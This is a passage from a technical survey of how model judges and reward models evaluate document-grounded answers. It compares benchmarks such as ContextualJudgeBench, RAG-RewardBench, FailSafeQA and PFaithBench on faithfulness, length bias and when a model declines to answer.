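A model judge receives the question, two answers and usually the documents behind them. Most of the judges below could read the source text, unlike those in the citation experiments. A generative judge reads both answers together and writes a verdict, such as "Answer 1", often with a reason. The order of the answers can affect its choice. Order can't affect a discriminative reward model, the kind described earlier, because it scores each answer separately.

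Oh and colleagues used generative judges on the WebGPT pairs. Their prompt describes a useful answer as one that addresses the core question accurately, makes no unsupported claims, and includes helpful details but little irrelevant material. It then gives the question and each answer with its own references. The judge returns "Answer 1", "Answer 2" or "Tie" and gives a justification.

In the railway example, a judge might choose answer B because the reference doesn't mention five working days, or answer A because only A gives the deadline. Both verdicts fit the prompt because it doesn't rank the criteria, whereas WebGPT's raters had a rough order of priority.

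### Eight judges on the WebGPT pairs

The table shows each judge's factor-level alignment with people and its agreement rate with the human labels. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Judge | Factor-level alignment | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.778 | 65.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.822 | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.689 | 60.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.378 | 55.1% |
| Tülu 2.5 DPO (13B) | 0.667 | 54.0% |
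| Mixtral 8x7B | -0.200 | 52.9% |
| Tülu 2.5 PPO (13B reward model) | 0.378 | 52.6% |
| Tülu 2.5 PPO (70B reward model) | 0.200 | 52.0% |

Gemini is only slightly better aligned with people than GPT-4o, ordering 41 of the 45 pairs of factors as people did, compared with GPT-4o's 40. GPT-4o's scores for length, coherence, helpfulness and fluency all lie between 0.045 and 0.048, so a few different verdicts could have changed their order.

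The factor scores themselves are more informative:

| Factor | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptiveness | 0.362 | 0.324 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.064 |
| Length | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.129 | 0.111 | -0.019 |
| Misinformation | -0.002 | -0.089 | -0.059 | -0.003 | 0.018 |
| Hallucination | -0.139 | -0.098 | -0.083 | -0.045 | 0.025 |

All four judges gave receptiveness the most weight, as people did. They penalised unsupported facts less than people did, although part of this gap may come from ties, which shrink the judges' scores but not the human ones. Dividing each hallucination score by the same judge's receptiveness score roughly cancels this effect. After this adjustment, the penalty for unsupported facts was 38% of the reward for receptiveness among people, 33% for Gemini, 30% for GPT-4o and 22% for Llama. The judges still gave somewhat less weight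 to support than people did, though PROFILE's hallucination factor is an uncertain measure of this.

Mixtral's scores are all within 0.064 of zero, so their order is mostly noise. Its negative alignment therefore doesn't mean that its priorities were the reverse of people's. A judge that always picked the first answer would also produce near-zero scores and agreement close to 50%.

### Similar priorities, different choices

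GPT-4o ordered the factors much as people did but disagreed with the human label on about a third of the pairs. This is possible because factor-level alignment does not measure how strongly each factor affects a choice. A judge that copied the rater's vote on one pair in ten and tossed a coin for the rest would have factor scores about a tenth of the rater's, but in the same order. With enough pairs, its alignment would be 1, but it would agree with the rater on only 55% of them. Tülu 2.5 DPO is not far from this, with an alignment of 0.667 and agreement of 54%.

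Whether an answer addresses the question is the strongest factor, but it still leaves much room for disagreement. When only one answer addressed the question, raters chose it about 68% of the time and GPT-4o about 66%, counting its ties as half. If their choices on those pairs were otherwise independent, they would agree on only 56% of them. GPT-4o's overall agreement with the raters was 65.4%, which suggests that they shared more than a preference for answers that address the question.

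A judge and a rater with the same priorities can also disagree because one detects an error that the other misses. If both rank faithfulness above completeness, but only the judge detects an invented sentence in answer A, the more complete answer, the judge picks B and the rater picks A.

WebGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, so GPT-4o agreed with the human rater about eight percentage points less often than a second human would. On a scale from chance to perfect agreement, the contractors were 46% of the way and GPT-4o was 31%. The true gap could be larger, because removing the human ties leaves clearer pairs, on which raters would probably agree more than 73% of the time. It could also be smaller, because a tie from GPT-4o presumably counts as a miss, whereas the 73% figure gives ties partial credit.

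Gemini and Llama did no better than the 176-million-parameter model that Xu, Song and colleagues had trained on WebGPT's votes. That model predicted the raters' choice in 61% of model-written pairs. The samples differ, but a small model trained on these raters' choices can apparently predict them about as well as a much larger model given only a description of a good answer.

The same judges agreed with people more often on summaries, with GPT-4o matching them on 78.4% of pairs, Gemini on 72.1% and Llama on 70.5%. Grounded answers may be harder to judge, or the people rating them may be less consistent, but agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

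*Judge's Verdict* (2025) evaluates model judges of RAG answers by comparing their agreement with human raters to the agreement among those raters. A judge counts as within the human range if its agreement is within one standard deviation of the human average, and as "super-consistent" if it is more than one standard deviation above that average.

### ContextualJudgeBench and a fixed order of criteria

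Another way to test a judge is to give it a rule and see whether it can apply it, rather than have it predict votes. Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench to do this. The rule considers declining, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, in that fixed order, and is the same one that ranked the railway answers B, A, C. Variants of those answers show what each step requires.

| Answers compared | Passage | Deciding criterion | Winner |
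|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Full | Declining, because the passage has the answer | B |
| B and C | Without the sentence about the account | Declining, because the passage lacks the answer | C |
| A and B | Full | Faithfulness | B |
| B, and A without the payment sentence | Full | Completeness | A |
| A without the payment sentence, with and without a note on bicycle tickets | Full | Conciseness | The version without the note |

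Later steps depend on earlier ones. Before choosing on conciseness, a judge must establish that both answers are faithful and that neither omits anything the traveller needs. If it misses the invented sentence when comparing the original A with B, it moves on to completeness and picks A. Its explanation about the deadline would be accurate, but its verdict would be wrong under the rule.

The benchmark has 2,000 pairs, 1,255 for question answering and the rest for summarisation. Xu and colleagues made the question-answering pairs as follows:

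- **Declining when the text has the answer.** They took questions with good existing answers and had a language model write a refusal for each.
- **Declining when it doesn't.** They took questions that the supplied text can't answer. A model wrote both the correct refusal and an invented answer, and the two are almost equally long on average.
- **Faithfulness.** Some pairs reuse human labels, including the error marks in QA-Feedback. For others, a model wrote an unfaithful rival to an answer that the researchers treated as correct. They reviewed the pairs by hand.
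- **Completeness.** Some pairs again come from QA-Feedback. For the rest, a model removed some cited points from a faithful answer and expanded on others, which kept the length similar.
- **Conciseness.** Besides QA-Feedback pairs, they used good answers into which a model had inserted direct quotations from the text. The preferred answers average 116 tokens and the rejected ones 281.

Xu and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and gave credit only if it chose the right answer both times. They call this measure consistent accuracy, and random choices would score 25%. The table gives results for some of the 20 models they tested, all released by early 2025. The last column also includes the summarisation pairs.

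| Judge | Wrong to decline | Right to decline | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 48.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| o3-mini | 95.2% | 34.4% | 76.4% | 40.4% | 20.8% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 41.2% | 20.4% | 51.9% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6% | 32.4% | 60.8% | 40.8% | 44.7% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 39.6% | 12.9% | 45.8% |
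| Skywork-Critic-70B | 82.4% | 11.2% | 48.0% | 36.8% | 21.6% | 39.6% |

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had the highest overall score. Conciseness in question answering was the hardest criterion for all nine general-purpose models. A score below 25% can mean that a judge kept choosing the longer answer or that its choice changed with the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to a bias towards longer answers.

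Some of these low scores may reflect a reasonable preference for answers that quote the document. Quotations make an answer longer, but they let readers check its claims, which is why GopherCite supplied them. The benchmark's rule determines which answer counts as right, and nobody asked readers which version they preferred.

The judges' other weakness was recognising justified refusals. This was the hardest criterion for several models trained specifically as judges, including Skywork-Critic and SFRJudge-70B. Both usually rejected a refusal when the text contained the answer, but a judge that rejects nearly all refusals would do the same, so the two refusal tests are informative only together. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges are biased towards substantive answers and that training them as judges may have made this worse.

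Model judges sometimes choose the right answer but give the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues took six judges that explain their verdicts and had GPT-4o check whether each correct choice rested on the correct criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only choices that passed this check were counted. The judges usually gave the right reason when the criterion was declining to answer or faithfulness, but often did not when it was completeness or conciseness. GPT-4o is an imperfect checker, since it scored only 45.8% on the same benchmark. A judge's explanation can also differ from what produced its verdict.

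**Simpler instructions and more votes.** Telling the judge only the criterion that decided the pair, instead of the whole order of criteria, helped most with conciseness and justified refusals. The gains were small overall because judges' verdicts still changed when the answers swapped places. Majority votes among three judges rarely beat the best of the three, because the judges agreed with each other barely more often than chance on most criteria. Taking the majority of ten verdicts from one judge also made little difference.

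### RAG-RewardBench and labels from models

Jin and colleagues built RAG-RewardBench from answers that 24 models wrote to questions from 18 datasets. Six search systems, including Google Search, supplied the documents. Alongside general tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, there are four tests specific to retrieved text:

- **Multi-hop reasoning:** the judge has to spot faulty reasoning in answers that combine evidence from several documents.
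- **Fine-grained citation:** it has to notice missing or excessive citations at the level of single sentences.
- **Declining:** the documents don't contain enough information, so declining is better than inventing an answer.
- **Conflicting documents:** some documents contain false information written by GPT-4o, and the better answer keeps to the truth.

Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) scored the answers on detailed criteria such as correctness, faithfulness and the precision of citations. Jin and colleagues discarded questions on which the four disagreed too much and averaged the remaining scores. They then paired answers whose averages differed by one to two points, which excluded near-ties and very easy choices and left 1,485 pairs. A graduate-level annotator labelled 50 pairs from each of the six tests, and the correlation with the models' labels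 was 0.84 overall. It was lowest for multi-hop reasoning (0.74) and citation (0.78).

Jin and colleagues tested 45 judges and reward models from 2024 or earlier. They averaged each generative judge's accuracy over both orders of the two answers, so random choices would score 50%. The last column includes the two general tests.

| Judge | Multi-hop | Citation | Declining | Conflict | Whole benchmark |
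|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 77.1% | 68.1% | 74.2% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 76.5% | 62.9% | 84.8% | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| Self-taught Evaluator 70B | 69.0% | 76.5% | 67.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.6% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 79.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 64.4% | 72.6% | 72.3% | 69.2% |

The best judge was least accurate on citation, and Jin and colleagues report that accuracy on citation was about ten points lower on average than on general helpfulness. The Self-taught Evaluator, however, did better on citation than on declining to answer or multi-hop reasoning.

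The four models that produced the labels were also tested on choosing the better answer in each pair, and they didn't do well. GPT-4o matched the labels on 69.2% of pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash on 64.4%, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 60.5% and GPT-4o-mini on 59.5%. The labels came from scoring each answer criterion by criterion, with detailed guidelines, and averaging over the four models. This evidently gives different results from asking one of those models which answer is better. The averaging may remove errors, but the only direct evidence for this is the human check of 300 pairs.

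Skywork-Critic came first here with 78.3%, yet scored just 39.6% on ContextualJudgeBench. The scoring rules explain only part of the gap. If a judge is right in both orders on a share $c$ of pairs, its average accuracy over the two orders is between $c$ and

$$c + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2},$$

with the maximum reached when it gets every other pair right in one order. For 39.6%, this gives at most 69.8%, which is still well below 78.3%. On justified refusals, its 11.2% corresponds to at most 55.6%, compared with 74.2% on RAG-RewardBench's declining test. A developer choosing a judge from one leaderboard could therefore get one that does badly on the other, even on a criterion with the same name.

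### Training judges on grounded pairs

Most reward models learn from general preference data, in which a refusal is rarely the better reply. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on grounded pairs instead. They started with questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, each with ten passages and labels for those that contribute to the answer. They replaced the short passages with full web documents where possible. If they couldn't find the document behind a contributing passage, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. The remaining documents for these questions are often on topic but lack the key information, so it is harder to tell that a model should decline than it would be with irrelevant text.

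Several families of open models wrote answers, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled them. For an answerable question, the preferred answer had to address the question and be accurate according to the documents. The rejected answer either didn't address the question or made claims the documents didn't support. For an unanswerable question, the preferred response declined to answer and the rejected one tried to. This produced 5,000 pairs, a tenth of them with unanswerable questions, and 4,000 of the pairs were used for training.

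Coman and colleagues trained the reward models, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters, on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The largest scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. The best existing reward model they tested, which was trained on 80,000 general pairs, scored 59.7%. Chance is 50% for these models because the order of the answers can't affect their scores.

The improvement was greatest on justified refusals. One Skywork reward model trained on general preferences chose the correct refusal over the invented answer in only 8.0% of pairs. Answer order doesn't affect its scores, so this is a consistent preference for invented answers. The largest RAGferee model chose the correct refusal 81.6% of the time. It also rejected unjustified refusals 92.4% of the time, so it hadn't simply learned to favour refusals in general. On completeness in question answering it scored 65.6%, about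 the same as the better general reward models (64.4%).

The comparison with o1 is less clear. Its score of 55.3% counts only pairs where it chose correctly in both orders, so its average accuracy could be between 55.3% and about 78%, a range that includes RAGferee's 75.2%. Coman and colleagues also trained generative judges on the same pairs and scored them the same way as o1. The best reached 53.9%, up from 37.3% before training but slightly below o1.

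To test whether the documents mattered, Coman and colleagues retrained the models without them, and scores fell to between 52% and 57%. They conclude that preference data isn't enough without the retrieved text. However, they also dropped factual accuracy as a criterion for choosing the pairs. This changed the labels as well as the input, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from each.

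**A benchmark that barely needs its documents.** On RAG-RewardBench, the RAGferee models did worse than the general reward models. Coman and colleagues then removed the documents from the test:

| Reward model | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Gemma 2, 27B) | 74.1% | 70.0% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| RAGferee (Qwen 2.5, 14B) | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| RAGferee (Mistral Small, 24B) | 61.5% | 67.9% |

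The general models lost only about four points, while the RAGferee models improved. Coman and colleagues infer that the benchmark mostly measures general answer quality, possibly because models wrote and labelled everything in it.

The small loss for the general models is good evidence that a judge can identify many of the preferred answers without reading the sources. The RAGferee models may have improved for another reason. In the conflict test, the right answer contradicts a false document, so a reward model trained to favour what the documents support will tend to get these pairs wrong when it can read the documents, and may do better when it can't. This would reflect different standards for grounded answers rather than a flaw in the benchmark or the judge. But this explanation applies to only one of the six tests, so it probably doesn't account for the whole improvement.

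RAGferee's labels also need checking, because DeepSeek-V3 produced all of them and Coman and colleagues did not compare them with human judgments. The reward models' good results on ContextualJudgeBench, some of whose labels come from people, suggest that they judge faithfulness and declining to answer well. The results don't show that readers would share the models' preferences.

Another approach, *FaithJudge*, doesn't require a large set of preference pairs. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes it as a model judge that uses examples of hallucinations people have marked, and reports that the examples substantially improve its detection of unsupported claims.

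### Stronger judges and partial answers

The published scores on the two benchmarks predate the current generation of models. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer benchmark for judges of systems that cite their sources. A small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), used a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to judge answers to questions that the supplied text only partly covers.

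The pilot scored answers with Claude Haiku, then again with Sonnet, a larger model. With Sonnet as the judge, the measured rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 on Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 on a Llama model's answers. The two models had looked equally faithful when Haiku was the judge, but Haiku looked clearly worse when Sonnet was. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own writing, but the two models also write differently, and the pilot can't separate these explanations. The higher count also doesn't prove that Sonnet was right about every additional claim it flagged.

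A stricter standard can also penalise the behaviour that developers want. The pilot applied RAGAS, a widely used automatic measure of faithfulness, to 20 answers that a person had labelled. RAGAS flagged unsupported content in all 20, including the five in which the person had found none. It treats anything the text doesn't state as unsupported, even arithmetic on figures from the text and the sentence "I don't have that information". For the shortened railway passage, a judge with this standard would mark down the partial reply that gives the deadline, because the reply also states that the document doesn't explain how to claim.

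## Models as writers of grounded answers

Models don't vote when they write answers, so PROFILE infers their preferences from sets of five answers that they write to target scores from 1 to 5. For document-based question answering, Oh and colleagues give the model a question, a reference text and the same description of a useful answer that the judges received.

For the railway question, a model might write:

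1. "Use your account."
2. "Send a claim through your account."
3. "Send a claim through the account that bought the ticket."
4. "Send a claim through the account that bought the ticket, no later than one hour before departure."
5. The fourth answer, followed by "Bicycles need a separate ticket."

The five answers form ten pairs, and in every pair the answer with the higher target is longer. The factor score for length is therefore 1, even though the fourth answer is better than the third because it gives the deadline, not because it is longer. The fourth answer contains everything the traveller needs, but the model still has to write a fifth that looks better.

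### Longer and more coherent

The table gives the factor scores for document-based question answering. People's scores come from their votes on the WebGPT pairs, and the models' scores come from the answers they wrote.

| Factor | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptiveness | 0.362 | 0.407 | 0.422 | 0.493 | 0.119 | 0.313 |
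| Length | 0.092 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.981 | 0.660 | 0.874 |
| Helpfulness | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.178 | 0.157 | 0.276 |
| Number of facts | 0.072 | 0.091 | 0.304 | -0.026 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Coherence | 0.067 | 0.865 | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.483 | 0.776 |
| Hallucination | -0.139 | -0.200 | 0.025 | -0.229 | -0.013 | -0.130 |

When GPT-4o wrote two answers with different targets, the one with the higher target was longer at least 96% of the time. People chose the longer WebGPT answer about 55% of the time. The gap between GPT-4o and people is nearly as large for coherence. GPT-4o's longer answers didn't consistently contain more facts, since its score for number of facts is only 0.091. Higher-target answers from GPT-4o, Llama and Mixtral tended to have a smaller share of unsupported facts. It is unclear which text PROFILE checked those facts against.

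Oh and colleagues report that length always ranks first for the models, but the scoring method makes this almost inevitable. Receptiveness, which is whether an answer addresses the question, is a yes-or-no factor, and pairs with equal values count as ties when the model is the writer. At most six of the ten pairs among five answers can differ, which happens when two or three of the answers address the question, so receptiveness can't score above 0.60. All five models in the table have length scores above 0.60, so length must rank above receptiveness for each of them.

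If only the answer with a target of 1 misses the question, four pairs differ and receptiveness scores 0.40, close to GPT-4o's 0.407. GPT-4o may therefore have treated addressing the question as a minimum requirement for any score above 1. Other patterns could produce the same number, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o gives less weight to receptiveness than to length.

### Do models judge like people but write differently?

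Oh and colleagues conclude that models share people's priorities when they judge answers but not when they write them. In the introduction to their preprint, they report that the best-aligned writer reached a correlation of only 0.289 with people, but they don't mention that this is Gemini's result for summaries of Reddit posts. In the final version, they describe the correlations in the other two tasks as similarly low, but the results in that version show much higher correlations for document-based question answering.

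The table compares each model as a writer and as a judge on that task. Kendall's tau compares only the order of the factors, whereas Pearson's correlation also uses the size of their scores. The Pearson figures here are calculated from the published factor scores.

| Model | Tau as writer | Tau as judge | Pearson as writer | Pearson as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.600 | 0.778 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
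| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.600 | 0.822 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.467 | 0.378 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral | 0.778 | -0.200 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Measured by tau, there is little evidence of a general gap in alignment between writing and judging. As a writer, GPT-4o ordered 36 of the 45 pairs of factors the same way people did, compared with 40 as a judge. That difference is small, because people's scores for length, helpfulness, number of facts and coherence are so close that chance could change their order. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral had higher alignment as writers, but Mixtral's result as a judge is mostly noise, so its difference doesn't show that writing is easier to align.

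The gap was much larger for summaries, where GPT-4o's tau was 0.156 as a writer and 0.822 as a judge, a difference of 15 pairs. People cared most about whether a summary matched the post's intent and formality. They disliked words that weren't in the post, but GPT-4o's higher-target summaries contained more of them (a score of 0.508, compared with -0.167 for people).

But tau also hides the most striking difference in document-based question answering. Length is the second most important factor for people, so a model that puts it first reverses only one of 45 pairs. Tau is the same whether the model's score for length is slightly above its score for receptiveness or more than twice as high.

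Pearson's correlation does reflect the size of the length effect, and by this measure four of the five models agreed more closely with people when judging answers than when writing them. With only ten factors, one large score can strongly affect the correlation. When receptiveness is excluded, GPT-4o's correlations are 0.81 as a judge and 0.66 as a writer, a much smaller gap.

GPT-4o's score for length was 0.965 as a writer but only 0.048 as a judge, lower than people's score. The claim therefore holds for length and coherence, which distinguish a model's supposedly good answers from its bad ones far more consistently than they affect its votes, but it doesn't hold in general for how models order all ten factors.

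The table leaves out the three Tülu models because their published scores for writing and judging seem to have been swapped. One of them has a length score of 0.033 as a writer and 0.884 as a judge, the reverse of the pattern for every other model. Their alignment figures are doubtful for the same reason.

The comparison also has no human writers. Oh and colleagues use people's votes as the standard for both settings because, they argue, people always judge text written by models. But choosing between two answers is a different task from writing five answers of increasing quality. Both answers in a WebGPT pair were attempts at a good answer, so the longer one could easily be worse in other ways. The writer of a set of five deliberately makes each answer better than the last, so several desirable properties are likely to increase together. A person given the same assignment might also write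 longer answers for the higher scores.

A more direct test is to ask people which of a model's answers they prefer. Oh and colleagues did this for summaries of 30 posts, with three raters for each pair. Across the five models they report, most raters preferred the summary with the higher target in 57% to 76% of pairs. Llama had the highest share, although its factor-level alignment as a writer was only 0.111. People can therefore prefer a model's higher-target summaries even when its alignment is low. Oh and colleagues point out that such a preference doesn't imply high alignment either, because a rater may choose a summary as the better one overall but dislike its length.

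### Does asking for five answers make them longer?

Because the prompt asks for all five answers in ascending order of score, an answer's target score always matches its position in the list. A model that wrote more with each attempt would get a high length score even if it didn't associate length with quality. Adding material is also an easy way to make one answer look better than the last. In one set of summaries about a couple with scabies, GPT-4o's higher-target versions added the ages of the people involved, which readers didn't need to understand the problem.

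To check the method, Oh and colleagues had Llama and Mixtral write summaries for each target score and calculated the log-probability each model assigned to its own text. The correlation between target score and log-probability was 0.975 for Llama and 0.82 for Mixtral. This suggests that the models favoured the higher-target summaries, especially since longer texts usually have lower total probabilities. However, later summaries in a list can reuse wording from earlier ones, which could have made them more probable if the calculation included the earlier summaries as context. The check also covered only 100 samples, all from summarisation.

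Their other check, which compared outputs written with and without a target, gave weaker support for this task than for summaries. The similarity between outputs without a target and those with a target of 5 was above 0.85 for summaries, but only 0.70 to 0.77 for document-based question answering. These figures combine all the factors, so an answer could be similar overall but differ considerably in length.

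The checks support using the highest-target answers as a rough guide to what a model normally writes. They don't show that the differences between the five answers reflect its normal preferences. Asking for each answer in a separate prompt, or for the highest-target answer first, would distinguish the effect of the target from the effect of the answer's position in the sequence. Until someone runs such a test, a length score of 0.965 is best read as describing how GPT-4o makes answers look progressively better when asked to.

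### Answers written by people

Comparing a model's answers with human answers avoids the need for target scores, but the people writing those answers need suitable material to work from. The 2021 WebGPT study compared the model's answers with those of Reddit users, who had no set of documents to follow. *RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison, in which people also wrote their answers from documents.

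LFRQA is a dataset of human-written answers to about 26,000 questions in seven fields, including finance, technology and biomedicine. For six of the fields, professional annotators saw the question, every relevant document and short extracts that earlier annotators had highlighted as answers. They had to combine all the extracts into one coherent answer and could add other useful information from the documents. The biomedical answers came from an existing dataset.

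One question was why a company should go public. The documents were three forum posts that mentioned raising money, letting shareholders sell their shares and making employees with stock options richer. The annotator combined these points in two sentences. About 65% of the answers draw on at least two documents, and some combine opposing views, for example on whether English speakers would understand the word "schadenfreude".

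Annotators added a citation after each sentence. Han and colleagues used these citations for quality control and removed them before the comparisons. A separate team checked 10% of each batch for missing information, irrelevant material, incoherence and citation errors. If fewer than 90% of the sampled answers passed, the whole batch went back for revision.

Han and colleagues then had models answer the same questions from retrieved passages, and used model judges to compare these answers with the human ones. The judges preferred the best model's answer to the human one only 41.3% of the time. Han and colleagues also report that the judges' verdicts correlated strongly with those of human raters given the same instructions.

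The judges could also call a tie, so the human answer did not necessarily win the other 58.7%. The annotators received all the relevant documents with the important parts highlighted, whereas the models received passages of up to 100 words chosen by a search system. If the search missed a document, the model could not use it. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from better material rather than better writing.

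The annotators' instructions also heavily emphasised completeness, and leaving out a single highlighted point counted as a failure. So the annotators weren't simply writing what they thought a reader would like best. Someone giving a quick answer about going public, for example, might have mentioned only raising money.

The judges compare the two answers without reading the retrieved passages. Han and colleagues left the passages out because they are long and often contain irrelevant text. This makes the judge's task easier, but it limits what the result shows about faithfulness. In the railway example, a judge could see that a model's answer mentions five working days and the human answer doesn't, but not whether the model had invented the detail or found it in a passage.

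The 41.3% figure is from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would compare. The experiment does show that a capable model of that time could lose to people who had complete evidence and clear instructions to use all of it.

### When the text lacks the answer

*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model does when it should decline to answer, which neither PROFILE's five answers nor the human answers in LFRQA test. Its benchmark, FailSafeQA, uses questions about the annual reports of US companies and has 220 examples, most with more than 16,000 tokens of text. In some tests the researchers removed the document, as if an upload had failed, and in others they replaced it with one unrelated to the question.

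A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated each response from 1 to 6, and a rating of at least 4 counted as a pass. When the document was missing or irrelevant, the tested model could pass only by declining to answer. The table shows the pass rates of some of the 24 models.

| Model | Right document | Irrelevant document | No document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin | 96% | 95% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 89% | 68% |
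| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 81% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 98% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 51% | 22% |

All six models did well when given the right document and the original question, so this test hardly distinguishes between them. But GPT-4o passed only about half the time when the document was irrelevant, and DeepSeek-R1 passed less than a quarter of the time when there was no document. For all but one of the 24 models, a missing document was harder to handle than an irrelevant one. This is surprising, because a missing document is an obvious sign that something has gone wrong.

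Across both kinds of failure, o3-mini passed 63% of the time when it had to answer a question, but only 27% when it had to write something such as a blog post. Kamble and colleagues suggest extracting the facts with a question first, then writing the longer text.

Palmyra-Fin came first with an average of 80% on the two tests, but Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, the company that makes it. Its lead over Qwen2.5-32B was only about one percentage point, too small to matter with 220 examples. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, may have favoured the Qwen models, although its own answers passed only 64% of the time.

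**Similar texts with and without the answer.** A search system is less likely to return an unrelated annual report, which is easy to recognise, than a document on the right subject that lacks the fact the user needs. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* tests this harder case with PFaithBench, its benchmark of 3,344 paired texts. The prompt tells the model to use only the text and to say "I don't know" if the text is insufficient.

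The benchmark covers 39 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, including some from 2026. The table shows results for several of them. A model is right on both texts if it answers correctly from the sufficient text and declines to answer from the insufficient one.

| Model | Answered without enough information | Declined despite enough information | Right on both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
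| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 16.9% | 18.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, not thinking | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

Even the best model was right on both texts less than two thirds of the time. Most models were more likely to answer when they should have declined than to decline when they should have answered. The paper reports this for 35 of the 39 models, although the figure is 34 by its average scores. Olmo 3 7B, by contrast, rarely answered without enough information but declined almost half the questions it could have answered from the text.

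The Qwen models can answer directly or use a thinking mode, in which they reason at length first. Of the 12 models tested both ways, 10 answered more often without enough information when they used the thinking mode. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate rose from 28% to 57%, while its accuracy when the text contained the answer improved slightly, from 79% to 81%. Qwen3.5-9B, however, did better on insufficient texts with thinking.

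The FailSafeQA results are also mixed. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o, but o1 and o3-mini did better. *Rethinking Faithfulness* suggests that some reasoning models may rarely decline because a common form of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and treats declining as an error. A model trained this way can only gain by guessing. The comparison of models doesn't test this explanation directly.

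**Answers from memory.** Some of the unsupported answers were correct because the model had learned the fact in training. This happened more often with larger models in most of the seven families. Given the shortened railway passage, a model might still state the company's refund procedure correctly from its training data. The traveller would be satisfied, but the answer would not be faithful, and it would be wrong if the company had since changed the procedure.

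Some texts meant to be insufficient may also have contained enough information to answer the question. For questions that need only one passage, a model rewrote the text, and human checkers rejected more than a fifth of the results. For questions that need several passages, the researchers replaced one passage with an irrelevant one and kept all 1,000 examples. If a reader could still work out the answer from some of these 1,000 texts, the benchmark would count a reasonable inference as an error. Several models did worst on these questions, including Qwen3.6-27B, which answered 79% of them despite the replaced passage when thinking.

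The scoring also has only three categories: correct, wrong and "I don't know". It has no separate category for the partial reply that gives the refund deadline and adds that the passage doesn't explain how to claim. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model declines at the right time, but not whether it does so in the most useful way.

**Texts that contradict the facts.** PFaithBench also tests whether models follow a text that they have reason to think is false. It pairs each of 791 questions with two texts, one that agrees with the real world and one that changes the facts. The correct answer is whatever the text says. Gemma 4 31B answered correctly for 85% of the true texts but only 42% of the altered ones. It declined to answer for 13% of the altered texts and gave an answer that the text didn't support for the other 45%. Accuracy fell from 86% to 35% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from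 90% to 54% for Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode.

If these models were giving the real-world answer instead, RAG-RewardBench would favour many of the responses that PFaithBench counts as failures, because it ranks true answers above ones that repeat a false document. A user with an outdated manual might prefer the true answer, but someone checking a contract needs the model to report its terms, however unusual they are.

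## Training models on preferences for grounded answers

Developers can train a model with one overall reward, with a separate reward for each criterion, on pairs in which they deliberately damaged one answer, or on the model's own judgments. These methods differ mainly in how precisely the training signal identifies what was wrong with the losing answer.

### One reward for the whole answer

Nakano and colleagues had to train WebGPT to use a text-based browser before people could compare its answers, so they fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then trained a copy of this model as a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons, and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

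In reinforcement learning, the model received a reward only after it had finished its answer, which gave little guidance about which of up to 100 browsing actions had helped. Writing explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. The researchers therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each search, which made training about twice as efficient.

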